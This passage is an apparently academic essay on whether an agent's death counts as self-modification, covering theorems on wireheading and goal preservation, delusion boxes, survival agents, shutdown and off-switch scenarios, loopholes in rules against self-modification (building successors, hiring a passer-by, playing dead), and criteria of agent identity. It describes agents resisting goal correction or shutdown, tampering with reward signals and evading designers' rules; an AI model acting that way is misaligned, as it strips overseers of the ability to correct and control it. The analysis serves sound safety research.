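| Hedonistic | 5 | 5.5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Rams the rock |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Drives round |

The ignorant rover values ramming at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, because it counts the samples it would have collected afterwards. AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, is also an ignorant agent, and might drop the anvil on its own head through the same kind of mistake. An agent can know that rocks wreck computers and still be ignorant in this sense, if it doesn't use that knowledge when calculating V.

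The realistic rover counts 1 for the sample and nothing afterwards, so it would accept the collision only if it expected much less from surviving. If it could expect only 0.05 a day by driving round, or 0.5 in total, it would ram the rock for the sample.

For the hedonistic rover, rewriting its utility function is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any future can be worth. The value of ramming is less certain, because a hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then, and a wreck has none. Everitt and colleagues stipulate that an agent that changes only its policy keeps its original utility function, which makes ramming worth 5.5.

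Unlike the earlier model, in which death was a missing percept, this one formally has percepts continue after the null policy takes over, and the original utility function keeps scoring them. The wreck gets 0 a day because it collects no samples, not because its history has ended. If the designers subtracted 1 from every daily score, each of the realistic rover's options would lose 10, and it would still drive round. The same subtraction reversed the choice about dying made by AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment.

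### What the theorems predict

Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of agent. Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. For every policy π and every history h,

V(π, h) ≤ V(π*, h) = 1/(1 − γ)

where V is the hedonistic value and π* is the policy of always setting the utility function to a constant 1. No plan can look better to a hedonistic agent than making itself satisfied with everything. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds that a bug lets it type in a command that changes its utility function. The result still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly foresees its later policy.

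Whether such an agent would then avoid destruction depends on whether its constant utility of 1 still applies after it is destroyed. If it scores 1 only while it is running, it cares only about continuing to run. If it also scores 1 after being destroyed, it has no preference between survival and destruction. Everitt and colleagues consider both cases possible and don't try to determine when each would arise.

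Theorem 15 covers ignorant agents. Suppose two policies, π and π̃, always take the same world actions but name a different next policy at one point in the history. Then

V(π̃, h) = V(π, h)

where V is now the ignorant value. The agent is therefore indifferent between keeping its present policy and adopting the null policy, and could do either. Real hazards are worse than this, because the damage usually comes attached to a world action with some attraction of its own. The ignorant rover isn't indifferent about ramming the rock. It would do so for any sample worth more than the 0.5 it could collect by driving round.

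For the realistic agent, let π₁ be the policy it starts with, which must be the best one by the realistic standard, and let πₜ be whatever policy it has changed to by step t. Theorem 16 states that, for every history h it actually reaches,

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

where Q is the realistic value of an action, measured by the original utility function. By the original goals, the action that the later policy picks is as good as the one the original policy would have picked.

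The proof is by induction. If an optimal policy chose a successor that would do worse after some possible percept, its current action would have less value than the best one available, so an optimal policy never chooses such a successor. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to it. This formalises Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, but only for agents that value the future in the realistic way.

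The theorem rules out only wasteful deaths. The realistic rover won't adopt the null policy while another policy would still collect samples. Once its wheels have seized and it can never collect another sample, the null policy is as good as any other, and the rover may or may not adopt it. Its later policies may also contain terrible instructions for situations it will never choose to enter, such as what to do at the bottom of a crater it always avoids.

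A realistic agent also resists attempts to correct its goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that gathers rocks and stays away from its user and the place where its reward function is stored, so that nothing changes the function. Judged by the agent's current goals, a successor that no longer gathers rocks is about as useless as a destroyed one.

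The guarantee depends on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose starting policy may fall short of the best one by up to ε. By step t, the expected loss from that point on can grow to roughly

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the most the agent could possibly lose. Suppose the rover tolerates an error of 0.1. It could then adopt a policy of collecting samples until day 39 and wrecking itself that morning. Seen from day 1, this costs only 0.9³⁸ × 5, or about 0.09. On day 39 it costs the full 5. A rover that stayed within 0.1 of the best plan on every single day would refuse when the morning came, but this one has already replaced the policy that would have refused.

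Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting loses some value, but it doesn't get worse over time, because it never adopts a policy it considers worse. These are worst cases, and they don't imply that a typical imperfect agent would schedule its own destruction.

### Why becoming inert never beats standing still

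Theorems 15 and 16 assume that the agent's beliefs and utility function are modification-independent. A function is modification-independent if it has the same value for any two histories that differ only in which policies the agent named. Under this assumption, what the agent perceives and values depends on its actions in the world and not on changes to its own code. Everitt and colleagues regard the assumption as mainly technical for beliefs, and reasonable as long as the agent's internals are protected well enough that percepts don't depend on them. They make it for utility functions because they wanted to show that designers needn't punish self-modification, since some of it, such as faster code, is beneficial.

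The assumption has a strong consequence for death. Take an agent that becomes inert at step 20. From then on its world actions are "do nothing", "do nothing" and so on forever. An agent that keeps its policy can take exactly the same actions. Since percepts and utility depend only on the world actions, the two futures have the same value:

value of becoming inert = value of standing still forever ≤ value of the best available policy

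Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that for every policy that modifies itself, another policy of equal value takes the same world actions without self-modification. At least one optimal policy therefore never modifies itself.

This holds even for an agent that can only do harm. Suppose the forestry machine's goal is to protect rare orchids, but it crushes them wherever it drives. It should stop driving, but parking would protect the orchids just as well as being scrapped. Being scrapped can be strictly better only if one of the argument's assumptions fails.

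This can happen if the world responds to the death itself. Suppose the space agency will send a second rover, also worth 0.5 a day from tomorrow, but only if the first one is destroyed. Ramming the rock is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the realistic rover. The ignorant rover reached the same figure by mistake, but here it is correct because the second rover will collect those samples. Driving round is still worth 5, so the rover should ram the rock.

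The agency must be able to tell a dead rover from one playing dead. If it relied on the rover's daily radio signal, the rover could switch off its transmitter and go on collecting. From tomorrow the two rovers would together bring in 1 a day, and the plan would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Switching off a transmitter is a world action, which an unmodified rover can take. A response to death gives an agent a reason to die only if the agent can't get that response without dying.

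Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, mention an extreme case. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. In that environment, an agent that wanted rewards to arrive, no matter who received them, would gain by turning into almost anything else. Modification independence excludes such environments because their rewards depend on the agent's code rather than its actions.

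The argument also fails when an action uses the agent's own body. In the model, pressing the paperclip machine's button is a world action, and the machine can pair it with any next policy, including its present one. It could therefore press the button, get 1,500 paperclips from the stamping line and go on to make another 1,000 itself. No real machine can do this, because the stamping line uses the metal from the parts that bend the wire. Similarly, the full model would let the rover ram the rock with its own body, keep its policy and drive on with the sample. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate what an agent can do to itself by allowing any modification at any time, and this also lets the agent avoid damage that a real one couldn't.

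One repair is to represent death as a state of the world, like the death-state that can replace AIXI's missing percepts. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent mortal if it has to contend with states in which its sensors, policy and actuators no longer work. If pressing the button leads to such a state, the machine has to choose between the stamping line's paperclips and its own. But the half of the action that specifies the next policy no longer has any effect. The repaired model gives the right answer about the machine's sacrifice by treating death as an event in the world, without having to call it a self-modification.

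Finally, the utility function may depend on whether the agent has died. The orchard machine that destroys itself after 20 years gets 6,400 tonnes, the sum of the harvests that follow. If it merely stopped work after 20 years and stood in the shed until year 100, the trees would bear the same fruit, but its total would be 0 because none of the harvests would come after its death. The two histories have the same world actions but different utilities, so if death is a self-modification, this utility function isn't modification-independent and Theorem 16 doesn't apply to it. The utility function of the forestry machine, which counts the trees standing after year 50, is modification-independent because being dead has no value for the machine beyond what the scrap dealer pays.

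### Agents whose code the world can rewrite

The argument about standing still also doesn't apply to the AGI that feared turning back into a paperclip maximiser. That AGI could have resolved to do nothing harmful, but a hidden virus might have overridden the resolution. The model of Everitt and colleagues excludes this possibility because only the agent can choose its next policy.

The earlier *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) drops this restriction. It places the agent's code inside an environment that can read and write it. At each step, the agent outputs a new version of its code along with its other actions, and the environment returns the version that will run next. In Ring and Orseau's 2012 paper, the agent also proposes its next policy and the environment determines which policy it gets. This describes the rover's accident better than the pair (a,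 π′) does, because the rover proposes to continue as before and the collision replaces its policy with the null one.

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. If c₀ is that code and cₜ is the code at step t, then

u = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and u = 0 otherwise

The survival agent treats every self-modification as a death, so it refuses a bug fix for the same reason that it avoids a falling hammer. The argument for the null policy instead treats death as one more self-modification.

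They also argue that an agent seeking rewards may behave the same way. The agent has access to a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. Since its reward is one of those observations, it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will do so, at the latest, once it thinks the probability of having such a box exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%.

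From then on, nothing in the outside world can raise the agent's reward, but a change to its code could still lower it. Ring and Orseau make this exact for a special case in which the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton". The simpleton takes the same action at every step, sets the box to show a reward of 0, and always outputs its own code as the next version. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is running, which is the survival agent's utility function. If both agents already know their environment, they behave identically.

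The simpleton is very close to the null policy, except that it resets the box, and the argument depends on that reset. If the box had stayed at its last setting, rewards of 1 would have kept arriving after the change, and an agent that valued them regardless of who received them would have had no reason to prevent the change. The reward-seeker protects its code only because losing it brings the rewards down to 0, whereas the survival agent values the code itself.

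Everitt and colleagues point out that Theorem 16 doesn't protect against the delusion box. A realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, because a successor satisfied with any move would win fewer games. But if its utility function counts the rewards it observes, it might still tamper with the program that reports the results.

Other goals lead to different attitudes to survival. An agent that wants to predict its observations can set the box to show something predictable, but it then receives no information from the world and can't see threats coming. An agent that wants to learn about its environment gains nothing from the box, since it already knows what it told the box to show. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent isn't equivalent to a survival agent. It has to stay intelligent to learn, so it protects its code, but it has little use for intact code in a world with nothing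 new to see.

In one example, death is temporary. Action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it at the next, while action 1 is harmless. Over 100 steps, a survival agent scores 100 if it always chooses action 1 and 99 if it tries action 0 once. Once the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment works this way, it never tries action 0 again, so it would not find out if the environment later became harmless.

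An agent with a goal outside itself would treat the deletion as a brief stoppage. If the paperclip machine loses 2 paperclips of output during the missing step and action 0 produces 5, it should choose action 0 whenever it can. Whether the restored machine is the same one doesn't affect this choice, unless the utility function refers to the machine itself.

Formally, the deletion is an ordinary change of code, from c₀ to nothing and back. A permanent deletion differs only in how long it lasts, which supports the view that death is a kind of self-modification. The middle step is odd, though, because the deleted agent has no program and so can't choose an action. The environment's rule has to restore the agent whatever action arrives, whereas an agent with a badly edited program might still notice the fault and correct it itself.

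### Whether anything is left to choose

The main reason not to treat death as a form of self-modification is that modification leaves something that chooses, while death may leave nothing. The model hides this difference by representing death as a null policy, which receives each percept, selects "do nothing" and selects itself as its successor. A parked rover could run a program that does this. A destroyed rover receives and selects nothing, and the model gives it the same policy only because every position in the sequence must contain one.

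A realistic agent can usually treat death as equivalent to the null policy without harm. It only needs to predict what will happen in the world if it contributes nothing further, and the prediction is often the same for a parked rover and a wrecked one. When the predictions differ, because the agency replaces only wrecks or because a destroyed agent's metal goes into the stamping line, the agent will miscalculate the expected utility of its death if it uses the null policy as a stand-in.

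Death is often not the most drastic change an agent could undergo by its own standards, though describing it as the limit of self-modification also suggests that it is. The AGI that feared a hidden virus would rather have been destroyed than go back to making paperclips, since once destroyed, it couldn't work against its goals. In a ranking of modifications by how bad they are for the original goal, death would come somewhere in the middle.

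Reasoning about a working successor is also harder than reasoning about a destroyed agent. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a suitable proof about it. Such agents run into the limits of what a system can prove about itself. If their reasoning about successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes. If it is too weak, they can't approve even obviously good ones. These difficulties arise because the successor will also reason. Destruction leaves a null successor, which does nothing after any history, and even a weak system can prove that.

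A more abstract objection is that modifying something requires part of it to stay the same. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that without some preserved structure there is no definite thing whose modification one could track. The mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, for example, copies a description that it doesn't rewrite while it is building. In Perrier's algebra, U is the operation that updates a system, and Π picks out the property that makes it count as the same system. The update preserves this property if

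UΠ = ΠU

meaning that it makes no difference which of the two one applies first.

Perrier writes about systems that rewrite the standards by which anyone would recognise them, but the condition is useful here too. If Π picks out the rover's metal, a collision that leaves all of it in one heap preserves the rover, and the heap is a modified rover. If Π picks out the rover's pattern of behaviour, the collision destroys that pattern, and it is hard to say what has been modified. Whether death is a self-modification therefore depends on what one had decided to call the agent, and the objection doesn't show that it never is.

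Tětek and colleagues suspect that self-modification may have no definition for agents embedded in their environment, because no clear boundary separates the agent from everything else. A designer can still stipulate a boundary. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a block of cells, one part of which is its "heart", and its utility is 1 for every step at which the heart's pattern survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. It may rebuild every other part of itself, and the heart may even drift away from the cells where it began.

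Unlike the survival agent, which guards every line of its code, this agent counts only the loss of its heart as death and any other change as a modification. But someone has to choose which part is the heart. Suppose the rover's designers choose its decision program, because they take death to be the loss of whatever does the choosing. A patch to the camera software is then a modification, and a collision that destroys the decision program is a death. Replacing the program with a better one is also a death, even though the rover still chooses its own route the next morning.

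## A rule against self-modification

Designers who worry about what an agent might turn into could forbid it to modify itself. Everitt and colleagues found no need to punish self-modification in agents that judge the future realistically and by their present goals, but designers may not trust an agent to do that. The rule's drawbacks depend partly on how often a good agent would have a reason to break it. In an online exchange in 2011, one participant claimed that a certain ideal agent would never have one, and another tried to refute this with the example of an agent that has a single button.

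### The claim

The ideal agent is a causal decision theorist that makes no mistakes and expects to face only action-determined problems. In these problems, each available action leads to various outcomes with fixed probabilities, regardless of what kind of agent takes it. According to the proponent, this agent will always choose not to modify itself.

A short argument supports the claim. Suppose the list contains three actions with expected utilities of 4, 7 and 9. The agent takes the one worth 9. If it first turned itself into a different agent, the new agent would have to choose from the same list, and whatever action b it chose,

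EU(b) ≤ 9

so the change couldn't help. It might do no harm either, since the new agent could also take the action worth 9. Strictly, then, the argument shows that the agent never has a reason to modify itself, which is slightly weaker than the proponent's claim.

Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor fills the closed box according to what kind of agent it expects to choose. It leaves the box empty for a causal agent, which therefore gets only $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers an agent that knows about the problem before the prediction and can commit itself to taking only the closed box. By this he means that the agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. He calls it uncontroversial that the agent should commit, since it would then get $1,000,000. If the commitment counts as self-modification,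 a rule against self-modification costs the agent $999,000. The change also resembles death in one respect, since the agent no longer exists as a decision-maker when the time comes to choose.

The proponent's example was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which someone who can predict the agent accurately offers it a benefit, but only if the agent will do something in return later. Like the paperclip machine bargaining with its neighbour, a causal agent would have no reason to do its part once it had the benefit, so it may change itself beforehand into an agent that wants to. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's alternative to the causal theory, would have the agent do its part without needing to change. The proponent hoped such results would help prove that an AI's goals stay the same through millions of self-modifications. The critic pointed out that the agent would have to learn from experience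 that the other party predicts accurately and keeps its promises.

### The button

The critic doubted that self-modification was a useful concept. An AI could leave its own code alone and build a harmful AI from scratch, so people have to get engineering right in general, and self-modification is only one kind of engineering. The proponent replied that the term should cover building another AI of roughly equal or greater power, but not building a toaster. The critic had never seen anyone use the term that way and asked where the line was. The proponent tentatively drew it at the point where the new agent is more powerful than the old one.

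The critic's counterexample was an agent in the US that has to deal with events in China and often reacts too late. It would do better to send a copy of itself. The proponent didn't think that an exact copy counted as self-modification, except in the trivial sense in which "do nothing" is an algorithm. The critic then supposed that the agent in China had a different utility function, because it could only estimate what the original valued from the information available there. The proponent objected that an ideal agent needs only to predict the results of its actions, not to see them. A copy in China might learn new facts and revise its probabilities, but its utility function would stay the same.

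To get round this, the critic stipulated that a different agent is already in China, switched off, with whatever utility function the critic chooses. The agent in the US can do nothing except press a button that destroys the US agent and starts the one in China.

Suppose the US agent's utility function assigns 10 units to leaving the button alone and 15 to what the China agent would achieve. The China agent's goal is not exactly the same, but it is close enough, and the China agent is in the right place. The US agent should therefore press the button. The critic regarded this as self-modification and thought, more generally, that a rational agent would modify itself whenever the gain in utility was large enough.

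### A dilemma about the successor

The proponent replied that the claim holds whether or not the China agent is treated as an independent agent. If it is treated as a mere consequence of pressing the button, everything it does is a result that the US agent predicted, so the US agent has just picked the better of two options and hasn't modified anything. If it is treated as an independent agent, starting it is a self-modification, but the result depends on that agent's choices as well as on the US agent's action and chance, so the problem isn't action-determined.

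The critic had already objected that the China agent's actions all follow from the US agent's decision to start it, which seems right. If a different kind of agent had pressed the button, the same agent would have started up in China and done the same things. The result depends on what kind of agent is in China, but the definition concerns only what kind of agent presses the button.

Treating the China agent as a consequence protects the claim but makes it trivial. Rewriting one's own code is also an action with predictable consequences. If such consequences never count as self-modification, then no agent ever modifies itself in an action-determined problem, whether it is an ideal agent or an incompetent one that scrambles its own program.

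Pressed for a strict definition, the proponent gave four conditions for an action-determined problem:

1. The agent comes into existence without any cause in the world, so nothing could have predicted it.
2. It receives a list of options.
3. It chooses one.
4. It disappears.

The proponent considered the first condition essential because it excludes predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. The condition also helps explain the dilemma. The US agent starts the China agent and can predict what it will do, so the China agent's problems aren't action-determined. But then no real agent's problems are action-determined. The proponent accepted this and compared the concept to a perfectly straight line, which doesn't exist but is a useful approximation.

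The proponent was less sure that the agent has to disappear. If it does, the claim becomes trivial for another reason, since the agent has no later choices for a modification to affect. Whether the button destroys the US agent also stops mattering, because that agent is about to vanish anyway and only has to decide whether to start the machine in China.

### Would the agent let another take its place?

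The proponent conceded that self-modification has no strict definition in the real world, but suggested one for mathematical models. Before the agent faces a problem, it gets the chance to have another agent face it instead. If the agent would accept at least one possible replacement, it counts as self-modifying on that problem.

This definition doesn't mention code, bodies or death. It gives the expected answer in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent would accept a replacement that takes only the closed box if the offer came before the prediction. When the actions are worth 4, 7 and 9, no replacement can do better than the original. The agent must also strictly prefer the replacement, since otherwise an agent willing to be replaced by an exact copy would count as self-modifying.

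An agent may want a replacement just because the replacement knows more. Suppose one of two crates contains 10 units of something useful, the other is empty, and the agent can open only one. If it doesn't know which is which, its best action is worth 5 units on average. An agent that knew which crate was full would get 10, so the original should let it choose. The result depends only on chance and which crate is opened, so the problem is action-determined, yet the agent self-modifies under the definition. The proponent's claim is therefore true only if the replacement has no more information than the original. Without that condition, the robot in the off-switch game would be modifying itself whenever it let the human decide on its plan.

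Whether pressing the button counts as self-modification also depends on how we define the agent's problem, even though the button does the same thing either way. If the US agent's problem is whether to press the button, no replacement could do better than to press it, so pressing isn't self-modification. If its problem is how to deal with events in China, it would prefer to let the China agent take over, so pressing is self-modification.

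By the end, the two participants agreed that one can define self-modification precisely in a mathematical model, but that neither had a definition for an AI acting in the real world. The critic wanted to discard the concept and didn't expect it to appear in a rigorous theorem about safe AI. The proponent wanted to keep it, since words like "human" and "AI" have no strict definitions either. Someone who builds a paperclip maker needs to be sure it won't turn itself into a staple maker, even if nobody can define exactly what that involves.

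The proponent has a point that a vague term can still pick out a real research problem, but a rule has to be more precise. An agent that looks for the best option the rule permits will use any gap in the wording, so designers would have to decide what the rule covers before they could rely on it.

### What counts as breaking the rule

If the rule counts death as a self-modification, the US agent must refuse a sacrifice that would increase its utility. It has to leave the button alone and get 10 units instead of 15, and the loss could be much larger if the China agent were more capable. Designers might accept this loss because they don't trust the agent's judgement of its successors. But that distrust is a reason to restrict which agents it may start, and it doesn't apply to a death that starts no other agent, such as the paperclip machine's.

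If death doesn't count as self-modification, the agent can get round the rule by building a machine with a new goal, starting it and destroying itself. The proponent had noticed that forbidding an AI to rewrite its source code wouldn't stop it from building something else. In the hitchhiker's case, a causal agent has a reason to build a replacement. The rule forbids the small edit that would make it keep the bargain, so the easiest permitted way to get the same result is to build an agent that will keep it and then destroy itself.

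Designers could also forbid the agent to create successors, as they might for an agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown, but they would then have to define a successor. The proponent suggests counting only agents more powerful than the original. Under that definition, the US agent could build ten machines, each with nine-tenths of its power and a completely different goal, but it couldn't install a faster processor, because the upgraded agent would be more powerful than the old one.

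If the designers tried to close these gaps by forbidding every change, they would also forbid memory. An agent that remembers a flood warning has changed, because it will act differently later. If a light shows each morning which of two sluice gates will jam that evening, an agent that can't store this information will choose the wrong gate half the time. The agent also couldn't check that it was obeying the rule unless its designers had given it a record of its original state, because making such a record would be a change.

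Everitt and colleagues count only a change of policy as self-modification, so learning is allowed. But a fixed policy can still produce a drastic change in behaviour. "Make paperclips until 1 March, then make staples" is a single policy, and an agent that follows it switches to staples without breaking the rule. A paperclip maximiser would reject that policy because of its goal, even without the rule.

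### Unavailable, forbidden or penalised

Suppose the designers decide that death does count. Pressing the button is worth 5 units more to the agent's goal than leaving it alone, and the designers have three ways to write the rule. They can make the action unavailable by deleting it from the list of options. They can leave it on the list but forbid the agent to take it, whatever the gain. Or they can subtract a penalty, k, from the utility of any outcome in which the agent takes it. In the last case, the agent presses the button if

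15 − k > 10

or in other words if 5 is greater than k.

| Form of the rule | Death worth 5 units | Death worth 500 units | Every option is a self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Refuses | Refuses | Has nothing to choose from |
| Forbidden | Refuses | Refuses | Must break the rule |
| Penalty of 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Takes the best option |
| Penalty of 8 | Refuses | Accepts | Takes the best option |

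Removing the action from an agent's list and forbidding it both stop the agent pressing the button, but the agents differ in what they know. An agent without the action on its list may never work out that pressing is worth 15, so it can't tell its designers how much they lose by the rule. It may also still have other actions with the same effect, such as dropping a book on the button. If the designers instead cut the wire, the agent can consider repairing it, and would give up as much as 5 units to do so. An agent that is forbidden to press the button has to understand what the rule covers, so it at least has a way to recognise that the rule also covers dropping the book.

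A penalty for self-modification makes the utility function self-referring, like the paperclip machine's bonus for surviving. The designers have to set it without knowing how much the agent might gain from dying. A penalty of 8 is enough when the gain is 5 but too small when the gain is 500. The same problem arises if someone later rescales the goal so that each old unit becomes 100 new ones but forgets to rescale the penalty. A death that gained the agent 5 then gains it 500, which exceeds the penalty of 8.

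An agent like AIXI adds up the rewards it receives. If the penalty is scheduled for the step after the agent presses the button, it has no effect, because the agent has stopped receiving rewards by then. The designers would have to subtract the penalty from a reward the agent receives before it dies, or represent death as a state with its own reward.

The agent may also avoid the penalty by paying someone else to press the button. Suppose a passer-by will do it for a fee of 2 units, and the rule penalises the agent only for pressing the button directly. With a penalty of 8, pressing the button is worth 15 − 8 = 7 and leaving it alone is worth 10, but hiring the passer-by is worth 15 − 2 = 13. The agent therefore still dies, and the outcome is worth 2 units less to it than if there were no penalty.

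### Actions that might be fatal

Nearly everything an agent does carries some risk of destroying it. Suppose the US agent can now repair its aerial, which would raise the value of its work from 10 units to 15, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling to its death and achieving nothing. Without any rule, the repair is worth

0.999 × 15 = 14.985

and a penalty of 8 for dying lowers this by only 0.008. The agent should go up. It would refuse only if the risk were above 22%, compared with 33% if there were no penalty. The penalty makes it more cautious without stopping it from working.

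An absolute rule is harder to apply when death is only a risk. If any chance of death breaks the rule, the agent can't repair the aerial, and it can't stand still either, because the roof might fall in. If only certain death breaks the rule, the agent may take a 99.9% risk of death for a trivial gain.

The designers could limit the agent's risk of dying to, say, 1% for each action. But the agent could then divide a job with about a 50% chance of killing it into 69 steps that each carry a 1% risk, and the rule would permit every step. A limit on the total risk over the agent's life would prevent this, but ordinary wear might use up that limit. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each day, whatever it does, would reach a lifetime limit of 1% in about ten days.

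Another option is to have the agent make its death as unlikely as possible, and pursue its goal only when doing so does not affect the risk. Such an agent would give up all its work to reduce its chance of dying from one in a million to one in two million. It violates the continuity axiom that Bales discusses.

It also seems odd to call a fall from the roof self-modification when the agent went up only to repair the aerial. The designers could limit the rule to cases in which the agent's death causes the gain. This would allow the repair, since the fall contributes nothing to it, and would still cover the paperclip machine, whose metal goes into the stamping line. But it would probably also allow the US agent to press its button, because the gain comes from starting the agent in China and the destruction of the US agent is a side effect. The rule would cover the button only if the China agent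 needed the US agent's parts or power, or for some other reason couldn't start while the US agent was running.

### Letting someone else press the button

Suppose an engineer will press the button at noon and destroy the US agent unless it objects. If it stays silent, its goal gets 15 units, and if it objects, 10. A rule that covers only what the agent does allows it to stay silent, even though it knows everything it would know if it pressed the button itself and the result is the same.

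The distinction between doing and allowing is hard to build into a formal model, because the model treats doing nothing as another action. If the designers exempt that action from the rule, the agent can still act beforehand to influence what its inaction will allow. For example, it could tell the engineer on Monday how much the China agent could achieve, then do nothing on Tuesday. The designers would have to decide whether Monday's conversation broke the rule, and forbidding it would prevent the agent from giving its engineer accurate and useful information.

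If the rule does cover omissions, the agent has to object. If the engineer ignores the objection, an absolute rule requires the agent to use any other means it has, such as locking the door or disabling the button. It would then resist shutdown like Omohundro's chess robot, although its own goal favours being destroyed. With a penalty instead of an absolute rule, how far the agent would go depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 3, silence is worth 12 units and the agent stays silent. If it is 8, silence is worth only 7, and the agent would give up to 3 of its 10 units to stop the engineer.

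The rule has a similar effect in the off-switch game if being switched off counts as death. If the rule is absolute and covers omissions and risks, the robot can't switch itself off, and it can't defer to the human either, because the human might switch it off. It can then only act without asking, which is the worst of its three options. A penalty of k would instead reduce the value of deferring from 6 to 6 − 0.4k, which is better than the −2 for acting without asking if k is below 20. The designers could also exempt any shutdown that the human orders, but whether the robot had broken the rule would then depend on who gave the order, not on what happened to the robot.

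## What makes a later agent the same agent

A rule that forbids an agent to replace itself, or a utility function that rewards an agent for surviving, needs a test of whether a later machine is still that agent. The test has to be for numerical identity (being one and the same thing) rather than qualitative identity (being exactly alike). Parfit illustrates the difference in *The Unimportance of Identity* with two white billiard balls, which are exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is still the same ball.

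*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) follows the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who held that there is only one kind of identity but that different kinds of thing have different criteria for it. A criterion of identity over time specifies which changes a thing can survive. Several conflicting criteria look reasonable for agents.

### Six criteria and five cases

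Let A be an agent and B an agent at some later time. Each of the following is a possible condition for B to be the same agent as A:

- Same hardware: B runs on the physical machine that A ran on.
- Same code: B's program matches A's symbol for symbol, wherever it runs. Memories and other stored data, such as a goal kept in a separate file, don't count as code.
- Same policy: A and B would take the same action after every history, including histories that never occur.
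- Same utility function: u_B(w) = k × u_A(w) + c for every outcome w, where k is positive. The numbers k and c allow for the arbitrary unit and zero point.
- Same decision procedure: A and B use the same rule to get from beliefs and utilities to an action, such as causal expected-utility maximisation.
- Unbroken causal chain: a series of agent-moments leads from A to B, each passing on the code and memory with which the next one starts. An agent-moment is an agent at the single time at which it makes one decision.

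A technician could copy the paperclip machine's program and memory to a second machine and then delete the original. She could instead switch the machine off for a month and restart it from its saved memory. She could install a better planning program with the same goal. She could leave the program alone but change the goal file from paperclips to staples. Or the owner could scrap the machine and buy one from another manufacturer, whose engineers wrote their own program to maximise the expected number of paperclips.

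| Criterion | Copying, then deletion | Pause and restart | Upgrade, same goal | Same code, new goal | Unrelated replacement, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Different | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Code | Same | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Policy | Same | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Utility function | Same | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Decision procedure | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
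| Causal chain | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Each criterion gives doubtful results in some cases. Under the hardware criterion, a machine that switches from making paperclips to making staples is still the same agent, but a copy on a second machine is not, even if it has all the original's memories and continues its work. Under the code criterion, correcting one typo in the code creates a new agent, but switching from making paperclips to making staples does not.

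*Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025) adopts the policy criterion, under which a duplicated or teleported agent remains the same agent as long as its policy is unchanged. But a patch that changes the agent's response to a single history would then end the agent, even if that history never occurs.

The utility criterion implies that two paperclip makers with the same utility function are one agent, even if they were built independently on different continents. It is also circular for goals that refer to the agent itself. If engineers copy a chess robot that values "my wins", we have to know whether the copy is the same robot before we can tell whether the two have the same utility function. The decision-procedure criterion is even looser, because it makes the paperclip maker and the chess robot one agent if both maximise expected utility in the same way.

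A causal chain can survive any amount of gradual change, but it can also branch. If a technician copies a machine and keeps the original running, chains lead from the earlier machine to both the original and the copy, but one thing can't be identical to two. Requiring that the chain not branch would avoid this problem, but whether the copy was the old agent would then depend on whether the technician had deleted the original.

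Combining the criteria doesn't help much. If B must meet all six, correcting a typing error still ends the agent, and if one is enough, nearly every maximiser is the same agent as every other. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as whatever stays sufficiently similar about the thing one has designated as the agent, so the answer depends on what one designates first.

### Whose rewards count

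In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, Laurent Orseau (2014) suggests testing what preserves a rational agent's identity by offering the agent a reward for an action that has other consequences. If the agent refuses, something in those consequences doesn't preserve its identity, because the agent that would get the reward is not the one that has to act.

In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) applies this test to two idealised agents that know their environment. A "locationist" counts only the rewards received at its present hardware, and a "contentist" counts the rewards received by any direct copy of its software and memory. At each step, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or move to other hardware for a reward of R. The contentist moves whenever R is larger than R′. The locationist stays whenever R′ is above zero, however large R is.

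The contentist becomes much harder to persuade if the move leaves the original running for one more step, with no reward, before deleting it. It gives the two copies equal weight, so the value V of always copying satisfies

V = ½ × (R + γV) + ½ × 0, which gives V = R/(2 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Never copying is worth R′/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and staying brings 1 per step, never copying is worth 10, so the contentist copies itself only if R is above 11. When the move left no temporary duplicate, anything above 1 was enough.

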